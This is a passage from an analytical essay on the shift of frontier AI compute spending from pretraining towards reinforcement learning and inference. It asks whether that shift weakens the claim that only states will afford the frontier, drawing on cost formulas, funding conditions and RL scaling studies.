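# The shift of AI compute spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference, and whether only states will afford the frontier

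## What developers buy with compute, and why some expected only states to afford it

Compute is the calculation that specialised chips perform when a company builds or runs an artificial intelligence model. It is usually the largest expense for frontier developers, those with the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. From 2012 onwards, researchers improved their models in large part by training each new one on far more compute than the last, which raised the price of the biggest training runs. Some observers concluded that eventually only governments would be able to afford them. Since late 2024, developers have instead put much of their additional compute into a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, into experiments, and into running finished models. How far this change weakens the argument about governments depends on what developers gain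 from each use of compute and when they have to pay for it.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets those numbers. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or part of one). Given "water boils at a hundred", an untrained model may predict almost any word. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make "degrees" slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of general skill as this process is repeated across a large share of the written internet.

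In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by attempting tasks instead of from existing text. A program or a person scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the model's parameters towards whatever scored well. For example, if the answer to a mathematics problem is 42 and three of the model's eight solutions end in 42, the adjustment makes the steps in those three more likely next time. Microsoft trained its Phi-4-reasoning model in roughly this way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in 2025 that the training used 90 rounds of 64 problems with eight attempts at each, or about 460 million tokens if an attempt averages 10,000. In the same analysis, it estimated about 2 trillion tokens for R1, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Models that learn by RL to write out long intermediate steps before answering are called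 reasoning models.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A customer pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, and the chips compute the reply token by token. RL also uses inference to generate each of the eight attempted solutions, so it is largely inference with scoring and adjustment added. A reasoning model needs more inference per question than an ordinary one because it writes more before it answers.

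Developers count the compute in a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Money enters through a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves in practice. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 28 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, that takes about 3 million chip-hours and costs about $6 million, which is also Epoch AI's figure. At half that utilisation, the same FLOP would cost $12 million. RL tends to cost more per FLOP than pretraining because it relies on inference, which usually achieves lower utilisation.

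### The final run, the research around it, and the customers

The final training run, including pretraining and RL, produces the released version of a model. Most published "training costs" refer to this run alone, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* explicitly warns of this. Developers also pay for compute to run smaller experiments, generate training data, train models they never release and serve their own staff. These uses and the final run together make up research compute, while serving compute is inference for customers.

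The two do not track each other, and even within research compute the final run can be a small part. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, of which roughly a tenth went to final runs of released models. The usual assumption two years earlier was a larger share. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) took the compute for developing a model to be between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, which makes the final run at least a quarter of the total. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one covers a year of a company's research and the other the development of a single model. Still, forecasts of the cost of the frontier based on final runs alone left out part of the spending.

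The final training run and the research experiments behind it are fixed costs, because a developer spends the same on them whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. A $1 billion run comes to $1,000 per subscriber with a million subscribers, but $10 with a hundred million. Serving is a variable cost, because each additional question takes more computation. It becomes more like a fixed cost when a developer has bought or reserved its chips in advance, since it then owes the money even if customers don't come.

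How much a fixed cost frightens an investor depends on how one counts the chips. Cottier and colleagues put the final run of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, at about $40 million, and the purchase of the hardware it ran on at about $800 million. The smaller number is an amortised cost. Chips keep most of their value after a run ends, so the method charges the run only for the value they lose while it occupies them:

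amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (total chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The 0.14 is the yearly fall in hardware value in orders of magnitude, so a chip is worth about 72 per cent of its price after a year. The last two factors multiply to 0.32, so a run that holds a cluster for three months uses up about 8 per cent of the cluster's value. Energy adds a small further cost. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised figure for studying the economics of building and selling models over time, and the purchase price for measuring the barrier to entry.

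Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it a mistake to quote the rental price in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and that the developer needs the same chips for trial runs, failures and other models. His objection is right for a newcomer that must first raise the money, but the amortised figure is a fair guide for a company with many other uses for the chips.

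### The affordability argument

The claim that only states will be able to pay for frontier AI needs several premises, which writers seldom set out together:

1. The cost of the largest training run grows faster than the budget of any private company.
2. That cost falls in one indivisible run, which a developer cannot spread over several sites, partners or years.
3. The developer must pay the whole of it before selling anything the run produces.
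4. Beyond some size private investors will not carry such a bet, and states, which have reasons other than profit, will.

If all four hold, there comes a date after which only states build frontier models.

Rapid growth in cost is not enough to leave states alone at the frontier. If the cost grows exponentially past what companies can pay, it will soon pass what governments can pay too, and the growth will presumably stop. For only states to remain, the cost has to settle between what the richest company and the richest state can pay, or states have to want the next model much more than investors do. Even then, few states could probably take part. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, and says that mid-sized economies probably face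 "insurmountable barriers" to developing frontier models independently. The argument also applies only to the frontier. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, observed that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly as algorithms improve, so an actor priced out of the newest models can build their equivalents a few years later.

### What the early forecasters claimed

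The forecasts go back to May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, reported in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every 3.4 months. They accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but they did not think the limit was near. One reason was that most neural-network compute already went to inference, so companies could move chips from inference to training or afford to buy far more chips for training. This almost directly contradicts the argument that only states could afford the frontier, because it implies that serving customers gives a company both the reason and the means to own a large stock of chips.

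Two months later, Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated how long companies and the US government could keep paying for the growth in compute. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because compute rose tenfold roughly every year while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He started from $10 million, his estimate for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, the share he gave for the Manhattan Project. Costs would reach $20 billion after a little over three tenfold increases, so companies could keep pace for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the government for 5 to 6.

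This is the closest any of the early sources comes to the affordability argument. By Carey's arithmetic, the period in which a government could pay and a company could not would last only a little over a year. He concluded that the trend had to end, and he presented the dates as upper limits. He did not predict that a government would step in.

In *AI and Compute* (2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser reached the same conclusion with more alarming numbers. They priced compute at Google's cloud rates and extended the 2018 trend. On that projection, the largest model would cost over $450 million to train by the end of 2021. Its cost would pass the $13.25 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, the annual cost of the Apollo programme in October 2024 and US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar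 doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. Estimates of Apollo's yearly cost vary. Lohn and Musser put it at 2.2 per cent of GDP, Carey at about 0.5 and Aschenbrenner at 0.4, but the trend is so steep that the difference moves the Apollo date by only seven or eight months.

Lohn and Musser said nobody would spend a year's GDP on one model. They expected the trend to break within two or three years because of cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of making many thousands of chips work on one model. They mention states mostly to show the scale of a cost, as when they call a $2 billion run "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". They advised the US government to invest in researchers' skills instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

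### What happened next

The trend broke earlier than these dates. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took 1,860 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took 3,640, less than double in about three years. A post titled *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* compared more systems and found under one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Lohn and Musser themselves noted that GPT-3 fell well below the trend line.

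Costs kept rising, but more slowly. Cottier and colleagues examined 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, and found that the amortised cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), whereas Carey's figures imply growth of five- to eightfold a year. At the end of 2023 the most expensive publicly announced run was still GPT-4's, at $40 million, or perhaps twice that at cloud prices, which is less than a hundredth of what the extrapolated trend implied. Growth slowed long before the cost of a run reached any company's limit, so the ceiling Carey calculated never constrained spending.

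Private budgets have since grown beyond anything Carey allowed for. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), the biggest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion this year on building compute clusters, about 2 per cent of US GDP. That is more than three times Carey's cap for the US government. The comparison somewhat favours the companies, because his cap applied to a single experiment, while the $670 billion pays for several firms' clusters, which will last for years and also serve customers. Still, private firms together can now spend a sum he thought only a state could find. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to put $100 billion into AI infrastructure at first and $400 billion more over four years. S&P Global reported the view that Stargate was a privately financed equivalent of the CHIPS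 Act, the US government's subsidy programme for semiconductors.

### Who holds the strict form

By 2024 the worry had reached the general press. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported in *Fortune* that some experts expected training to become unaffordable soon. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their growth rate and expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion by 2027, a level at which they concluded only a handful of "large companies and government institutions" could operate. On that forecast, large companies could still afford the frontier alongside governments, while academics and smaller firms could not. They also cited Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, who expected runs costing close to a billion dollars within the year and up to ten billion within two years.

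Aschenbrenner is the writer readers most often associate with a state takeover of AI, but his case hardly depends on cost. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. His reasons were that private laboratories cannot protect their models from Chinese espionage, that no chief executive should command a weapon that powerful, and that commercial competition would push companies to race through the most dangerous period. He wrote that security alone was in some sense a sufficient reason, and he treated Congress appropriating trillions as a consequence of the project. He was confident in private finance, expecting AI revenue to pay for clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thought power and construction were tighter limits than willingness to spend.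 The one exception was a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, which he said would "perhaps" take a national consortium.

He also cited a precedent that weighs against the idea that private investors must balk before states do. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in a year, while private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totalled around 40 per cent of one year's British GDP. Spread over the decade, the railway investment still averages about 4 per cent a year. Investors have put up very large sums when they expected to charge for the result.

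Others who discuss a state project also start from rivalry. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that such a project could bring compute scaling forward by two years, which assumes that private developers would reach the same scale later anyway. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about spending, capability and military importance but disputes that a state takeover follows. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, comes closest to the argument's last premise. He points out that firms just behind the leaders already struggle to see a business case, and that a country which regards frontier AI as a vital asset can partly ignore the economics.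 He argues that a determined state could pay where investors would not, which leaves open whether investors will stop paying.

The strict "only states" claim combines arguments from these sources, none of which defends all four premises. Carey, like Lohn and Musser, describes runaway costs but not a state taking over. Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over but doesn't expect costs to become unaffordable. Cottier and colleagues describe a rising cost barrier that large companies can still clear.

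### The premises that a change in compute could touch

The shift from pretraining towards RL and inference affects each premise differently, and its effect on cost growth is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL stage cost about $1 million and used a fifth of the compute that went into pretraining DeepSeek-V3. It also expected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year and then grow about fourfold a year, like training compute overall. If that forecast is right, the shift pauses the rise in cost only temporarily.

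The premise of a single indivisible run looks weaker for RL. A model's attempts at a task do not depend on one another, so many copies of the model can produce them separately, whereas in pretraining the chips must constantly exchange results. Developers can also scale up RL in stages and sell models along the way. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 four months after o1, with about ten times the training compute by its own account, and sold o1 in between. If that pattern is general, developers no longer have to pay the whole cost before the first sale, and the larger the share of compute that serves customers, the more of the cost rises and falls with revenue. Research compute remains an exception, because developers must pay for experiments before earning revenue from them, whatever training method they test.

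Investors' willingness to pay should then depend on whether revenue from serving can also cover the research. But a cheaper or more divisible frontier would not reduce states' willingness to pay where it rests on espionage, military rivalry or fear of dependence, as it does in the arguments of Aschenbrenner, the commission and Leicht.

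## Economic arguments: how the kind of compute affects who can pay

Whether private money can fund frontier AI depends partly on the stage of a model's development or use at which developers add compute. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), which he revised in October for the Centre for the Governance of AI as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He started from press reports that the leading developers had gained little from pretraining models much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI had also shown that its reasoning model o1 scored better on a mathematics test with more RL and with more computation per question. Ord supposed that developers would now scale up inference. They could use it to serve customers or use it inside the laboratory, and he asked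 what would follow in each case.

### Ord's two scenarios

In the first scenario, most of the extra compute goes into answering customers. The pretrained model stays roughly the same size but performs better because it writes and checks more before it replies. Ord argues that developers have until now sold language models much like other software, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer. This cost structure rewards firms for cutting prices to win customers and tends to leave only a few firms in the market. If the next hundredfold increase in compute went into deployment, each answer would cost much more to produce, and smaller firms might be able to compete. Developers would also have less need for a single huge site, because chips that serve separate customers can be in separate places. A government that hoped to influence developers by speeding up approvals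 for their power plants would therefore lose some of that influence.

The kind of compute would also affect how much the first systems able to do a person's job cost to run. If their ability came from pretraining, Ord expects that they might cost far less than a human wage, so their owner could run many copies at a profit and spend the profit on more chips. If it came from longer inference, they might cost more than the person. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he imagined a system on track to cost $1 an hour that instead costs $10,000 an hour, because its developer had replaced a 10,000-fold increase in pretraining with inference.

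That example multiplies the running cost by ten for every tenfold increase in pretraining forgone, which roughly matches the rule of thumb in the February essay. Ord counts one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of inference as worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so replacing one order of magnitude of pretraining takes about 1.4 of inference. But a model with ten times the pretraining would also have been about three times larger, and so half an order of magnitude more expensive to run. Subtracting that leaves a net increase in running cost of close to one order of magnitude. The $10,000 figure applies this exchange four times over, well beyond the range in which it holds for most tasks.

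A system that costs $10,000 an hour would bring in little revenue to fund its successor, since few buyers have work worth that much per hour. Ord expects that policymakers and safety researchers could examine such systems before these changed the economy. A state could then be an early customer, which costs far less than building such a system.

In the second scenario, developers use the inference to make training data. A reasoning model writes many proofs and programs, software checks them, and the developer adds the best ones to the next model's pretraining data. If a shortage of good data held pretraining back, this would let pretraining grow again, along with the cost that worries proponents of the affordability argument.

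Ord also describes a more ambitious version, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification and illustrates with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The program ran its network thousands of times per move to search ahead, which made it play better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the moves that the search had found, and repeated the cycle every 25,000 games, for 29 million games in total. The final program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had given the network some of the strength that would otherwise have required search at every move. A language model improved in this way would be expensive to make and cheap to run, like software, and its developer could reach human-level ability before anyone outside knew.

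Ord's October report leaves his essay's claims about the business model and data centres almost unchanged but weakens several others. In the essay, he argued that deployment inference derails regulations that apply only to models above a set amount of training compute. In the report, he writes that it "potentially" undermines them, and adds that regulators need not abandon such thresholds because the most capable models will probably still be those that used a lot of compute. He now expects deployment inference to reduce only "somewhat" the importance of protecting a model's parameters from theft, and of models whose parameters anyone can download. He imagines pretraining stalling at the level of GPT-5 rather than GPT-4. He is also more doubtful about iterated distillation, because no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models.

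A smaller change in Ord's assumptions matters more for cost. In February he assumed that the RL needed to teach a model to reason was a comparatively small one-off expense. In October he assumed instead that the gains from RL were small, citing xAI's model Grok 4. It reportedly took about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, yet improved little. Who can pay depends more on the size of the expense than on the size of the gain, and judging by Grok 4, the expense was no longer small.

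### When customers pay for the next model

Ord describes where costs would move without working out when customers would cover them. The condition is short. Let R be the revenue that a developer earns while one generation of its models is on sale, and B the research bill for that generation. Let g be the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers. If the next generation's research costs a times as much, customers pay for it only if

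gR ≥ aB

If a developer's revenue doesn't cover its serving and research costs, investors, lenders or its other businesses have to cover the shortfall. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion and spends $4 billion on serving and $5 billion on research. Its gross margin is 60 per cent and it has a surplus of $1 billion. If its next research bill is $15 billion, the $6 billion left after serving falls $9 billion short. To cover that bill without outside money, revenue would have to reach $25 billion at the same margin, because 60 per cent of 25 is 15.

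Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that each model earns back its own research cost while the company loses money because of spending on the next one. In these symbols, they claim that gR ≥ B, which is weaker than gR ≥ aB, so their companies could still need investors even if they are right.

Whether the margin g is positive or negative matters first. Understanding AI contrasts Amazon, which might sell a CD for $9.95 after buying it for $7 or $8, with the cinema subscription company MoviePass. The typical MoviePass customer paid $9.95 and used more than that in tickets, so each such customer added to the company's losses. A developer with a positive margin whose revenue doesn't yet cover its bill is in Amazon's position, provided that its revenue can eventually catch up.

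If revenue and research spending both triple each generation, the gap in the example triples too, from 9 to 27 to 81. Dividing the condition through by aR shows that research can take at most g/a of revenue. With a 60 per cent margin and threefold growth, that limit is 20 per cent, but research takes 50 per cent in the example. Either revenue has to grow faster than research for a while, or the growth of research has to slow. If the next research bill were only 1.2 times the last, the same company could just cover it.

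Published estimates of growth in research spending mostly cover the final training run, which is only part of that spending. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites growth of 3.5 times a year since 2020, faster than the average since 2016 that Cottier and colleagues measured. In a scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the cost of a frontier run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Those increases amount to growth of 1.9 and 2.2 times a year. If spending grows between 1.9 and 3.5 times a year, a developer with a 60 per cent margin could spend between about a third and a sixth of its revenue on research without outside money.

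A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* made the same point by counting chips. At a 50 per cent margin, a developer can serve customers with half its compute, and the revenue pays for the other half, which it uses for research. This balances while its total compute stays the same. But if it needs three times the compute next year, and wants to use as much for research now as it will use for serving customers then, research alone will take one and a half times all the chips it has now.

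R also depends on how long a model sells. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) compared frontier models to infrastructure that loses value quickly, because a rival or a successor soon takes the customers. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, and they estimated that the gross profit of those months was less than OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the model's release.

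### Which inference customers pay for

Ord approximates the compute that a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + (post-training) + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the pretraining data, d the number of questions customers ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model of GPT-4's class he takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 10³, so that deployment overtakes pretraining after ten billion questions.

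He leaves post-training, which includes RL, as a single term. Most of RL's compute has the same form as the previous product, with attempts multiplied by parameters and by tokens per attempt. RL and serving are similar work for the chips, but customers set d by asking questions, while the developer chooses the number of RL attempts and owes the money for them before any customer has asked anything. RL therefore belongs in B, along with experiments and the staff's own inference, and only serving stays outside it.

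The company in the example could try to improve its product by tripling its research spending or by tripling the compute used for each answer. The table assumes that customers who choose the longer answers pay three times as much for them.

| Case | Revenue | Serving cost | Left after serving | Next research bill | Surplus or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
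| Research bill triples | 10 | 4 | 6 | 15 | −9 |
| All answers use triple the inference | 30 | 12 | 18 | 5 | +13 |
| A third of answers do | 16.7 | 6.7 | 10 | 5 | +5 |

If nobody wants the longer answers, the developer can stop offering them and return to the first row, but it has still spent the 15 on research if nobody wants the resulting product. Some evidence suggests that a minority of users will pay for longer answers. Ord notes that OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the version of its models that uses the most inference. But if competition forces the developer to give longer answers at the old price, serving costs 12 against revenue of 10, so it loses money on serving, as MoviePass did.

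Serving does not always bring in money, either. Sevilla and colleagues estimated from press reports that 40 to 50 per cent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went on users who pay nothing. That spending grows with use but does not directly increase revenue. Developers also need RL to make long answers worth buying, so the research bill in the last two rows would probably rise above 5.

A shift to deployment inference therefore helps critics of the affordability argument much more than a shift to RL does. The extra cost of deployment inference arises when a paying customer uses the model, but the developer must pay for RL upfront. A dollar of RL counts against the self-funding condition exactly as a dollar of pretraining does. RL helps the critics mainly because it is easier to divide into stages than pretraining.

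### The exchange between training and inference

Developers have some choice between using more compute for training and using more for inference. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines five techniques for reducing one by increasing the other while keeping performance the same. The simplest is repeated sampling, in which a model writes many programs for one problem, software tests them, and the user gets one that passes. For AlphaCode, a program-writing system, about 30 times the inference per problem made up for a training run a tenth of the size. Other techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute. A developer can train a smaller model on more data than would minimize training compute. At the limit, this takes about 16 times the training compute and cuts the compute per answer to about a fifth. A developer can also prune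 a model by deleting its least useful parameters and retraining the rest. Pruning a network to a tenth of its size takes about 4.5 times the training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference could replace a tenfold increase in training. Where a computer can easily check answers and failures do no harm, they expected that up to a millionfold increase in inference could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training, though they had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. When they tested programs that play the board game Hex, the tradeoff disappeared as play approached perfection.

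Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in July 2023, before reasoning models existed, and gave no rate for them. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked their estimate on newer models. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a score of 70 per cent using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, in line with the 2023 estimate, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The true rate in FLOP may be lower still, because models with less training are usually smaller and use less compute per token. It remains within or near the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave. In the same data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference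 budget and gains from longer answers eventually stopped, so long inference could not take a lightly trained model to the top scores.

Whether a developer should spend more on training or on answers depends on how much people use the model. At AlphaCode's rate, cutting the cost of training to a tenth multiplies the cost of answers by 32. If the full training run costs 100 and all the answers the model will ever give cost 1, the smaller run lowers the total from 101 to 42. If the answers cost 100, it raises the total from 200 to about 3,200. So an organisation with a few hard questions, such as a government department or a developer's own research staff, does best with a smaller run and long answers, within the limits just described, while a company with hundreds of millions of customers does best to train more so that each answer needs less compute.

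This partly undoes Ord's first scenario. The more customers use expensive answers, the more a developer gains by spending on training that shortens them, and that spending is a fixed cost. There are signs that developers do this. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by a factor of about 0.58 a year, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had expected companies to economise on inference in the models they sell widely, and to keep more capable, inference-heavy versions for internal use or a few customers.

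Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule for dividing compute between the two. If β orders of magnitude of extra training save α orders of magnitude of inference, a developer reaches a given performance with the least total compute by using α/(α+β) of it for training and the rest for inference. When the rate is one for one, a developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each, cutting its total from 101 to 20. The 2023 report's average rates are 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for 1 of training with repeated sampling, and 0.7 for 1.2 with extra training data. These put the training share between 37 and 60 per cent, so neither use should be much larger than the other. Epoch AI found that this roughly matched OpenAI at the time. By Altman's account, OpenAI generated about 36 trillion tokens a year, while training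 a model took about 10 trillion tokens, each needing roughly three times as much compute. The rule assumes that developers can predict demand, and it fails once they have used up the known ways of trading one for the other.

A developer that divides its compute equally between training and serving, and does no other research, needs a 50 per cent margin to fund a next training run of the same size and a 75 per cent margin to fund one three times as large. If it also runs experiments, it needs higher margins.

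### Why high fixed costs favour a few large firms

A supplier's fixed cost per customer falls as it gains customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) therefore concluded that the market tends strongly towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can meet demand more cheaply than several, and that a newcomer has to start at large scale to compete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) made a similar argument, based on large upfront investment and small costs per query. Deployment inference would raise the cost per query, which is why Ord thought it might let smaller firms in.

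Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives another reason why scale can be profitable. Doubling the chips that run a model doubles its output, and doubling its training compute as well makes each running copy more productive. If output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is about 1, doubling both gives about four times the output. A company whose output grows faster than its compute has a better chance of meeting the self-funding condition. But Epoch AI set aside the effect on prices, which determines whether the extra output brings in more revenue. If customers pay a quarter as much per unit for four times the output, revenue stays the same while the compute bill doubles.

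The only estimate of how prices follow training costs comes from a sample of only 18 models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that a 1 per cent higher training cost was associated with a 0.43 per cent higher price for inference, a result of borderline statistical significance. If that estimate is right, a model that costs three times as much to train sells for about 1.6 times the price. At a constant margin, its developer would need to sell nearly twice as much output for gross profit to rise in proportion to the training cost.

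A company that sells more may just be taking customers from its rivals. Suppose that five companies like the one in the example share a market worth 50, and each faces a research bill of 15. None of them can pay it from the 6 it keeps after serving. If only two remain, each has revenue of 25 and keeps 15, enough to pay the bill, although the market has not grown. *Memory Scarcity* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It predicts that cheaper models will satisfy most users and that frontier developers will recover their costs from a minority who need the best.

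Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe economies of scale that may concentrate the market, but also fierce competition among its leaders. That competition holds down the profit margins that would fund each leader's research. *AI monopolies*, a summary of the paper by the journal Economic Policy, adds that AI developers have growing reasons to integrate with suppliers of chips and data. A developer inside a larger company could also draw on that company's other profits.

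As the market concentrates, fewer companies can pay for frontier compute, but each remaining company can pay more. The frontier would be left to states alone only if even a company with the whole market's revenue could not pay for the next round of compute. States often regulate or own natural monopolies such as water networks, but they do so to limit the supplier's power over its customers, even when the supplier could easily fund itself.

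### Stopping or continuing step by step

Investors do not have to cover the whole gap at once if developers can divide the spending. Suppose a model costs 15 to develop, has an even chance of succeeding, and returns 24 if it does. An investor who must commit the 15 at the start expects to get back 12, and refuses. If the developer can spend 5 first and learn from the result whether the rest will succeed, the investor expects to pay 5 plus half of the remaining 10, or 10 in total, and still expects to get back 12. The investor now accepts, although the project and its odds are the same. Private investors are deterred by the amount they must commit before learning anything, which bears on the affordability argument's premise that they will refuse a bet beyond some size.

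OpenAI sold o1 on the way to o3, which suggests that RL suits such staging better than pretraining does. The example works only if early results predict later ones, and a small RL run may not predict much about one ten times larger. If the first 5 reveals nothing, the investor is no better off than with a single bet.

On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei treated each model as a business with its own profit and loss. If the gains stopped, he expected a one-time loss on the last model, after which "the business returns to whatever scale it was at", as quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. On this view, investors risk roughly one generation's spending and keep the business that serves the existing models. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* objects that models with freely available parameters might match an expensive model within six months, before it has earned back its cost.

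The LessWrong post extends the reply to the whole industry. If one company stops training, it loses its customers to those that continue. But if no company can raise the money for the next generation, no competitor will overtake the existing models, and their owners can keep selling them and use the proceeds to pay for slower improvements. The post infers that serving is profitable from the much lower prices that independent hosts charge for a comparable open model. This evidence is indirect, and the commenter's estimates suggest that large frontier models cost much more to run.

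Contracts limit investors' ability to stop. A developer that has signed minimum purchase commitments must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so it has already committed to paying for several future steps. If investors then stopped, Amodei's one-time loss would include years of capacity bought for models that were never trained.

Where spending can still be divided into steps, a shortage of money slows progress at the frontier, but companies remain there. A state could go further only by paying for a step that investors had declined to fund after seeing the same early results.

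## Experiments on scaling: how much capability extra reinforcement learning and inference buy

Investors can fund RL in steps only if a small run predicts what a larger one will achieve. Developers have made such predictions for pretraining for years, because a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. In late 2025, researchers began to publish similar curves for RL on language models. These curves also show how quickly the gain from each extra unit of RL shrinks, and so how expensive further improvement would be.

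### RL on a fixed model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour's work by one AI chip. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set. After every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers. That share followed an S-shaped curve:

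P = P₀ + (A − P₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ˢ)

Here C is the RL compute spent so far, P₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. The best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 61 per cent and, in one set of runs, a steepness of about 2.

Suppose a model starts at 21 per cent, so it has 40 points to gain, and the first unit of compute adds 20. By the formula, the total gain is 36 points after 3 units and 39.6 after 10, so the second and third units add an average of 8 points each and the next seven about half a point each. Another ninety units would add less than half a point in total.

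A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted its score at 100,000. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 45,000. An investor could therefore fund the next doubling of a run with some confidence, but the study did not test a tenfold increase, roughly the step OpenAI took from o1 to o3. The predictions hold only for stable recipes. Some methods broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

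The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. Scout, a larger model, beat the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer whose scores have levelled off therefore gains little from a longer run, and does better to spend on a larger model, longer attempts or a better recipe.

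Finding a better recipe also takes a lot of compute. The longest run used no more than a quarter of the compute in the whole study, and a single test of one design choice took up to 16,000 hours. So when a curve levels off, the developer may shift spending from the final run to experiments without reducing the total.

### Larger models and more pretraining

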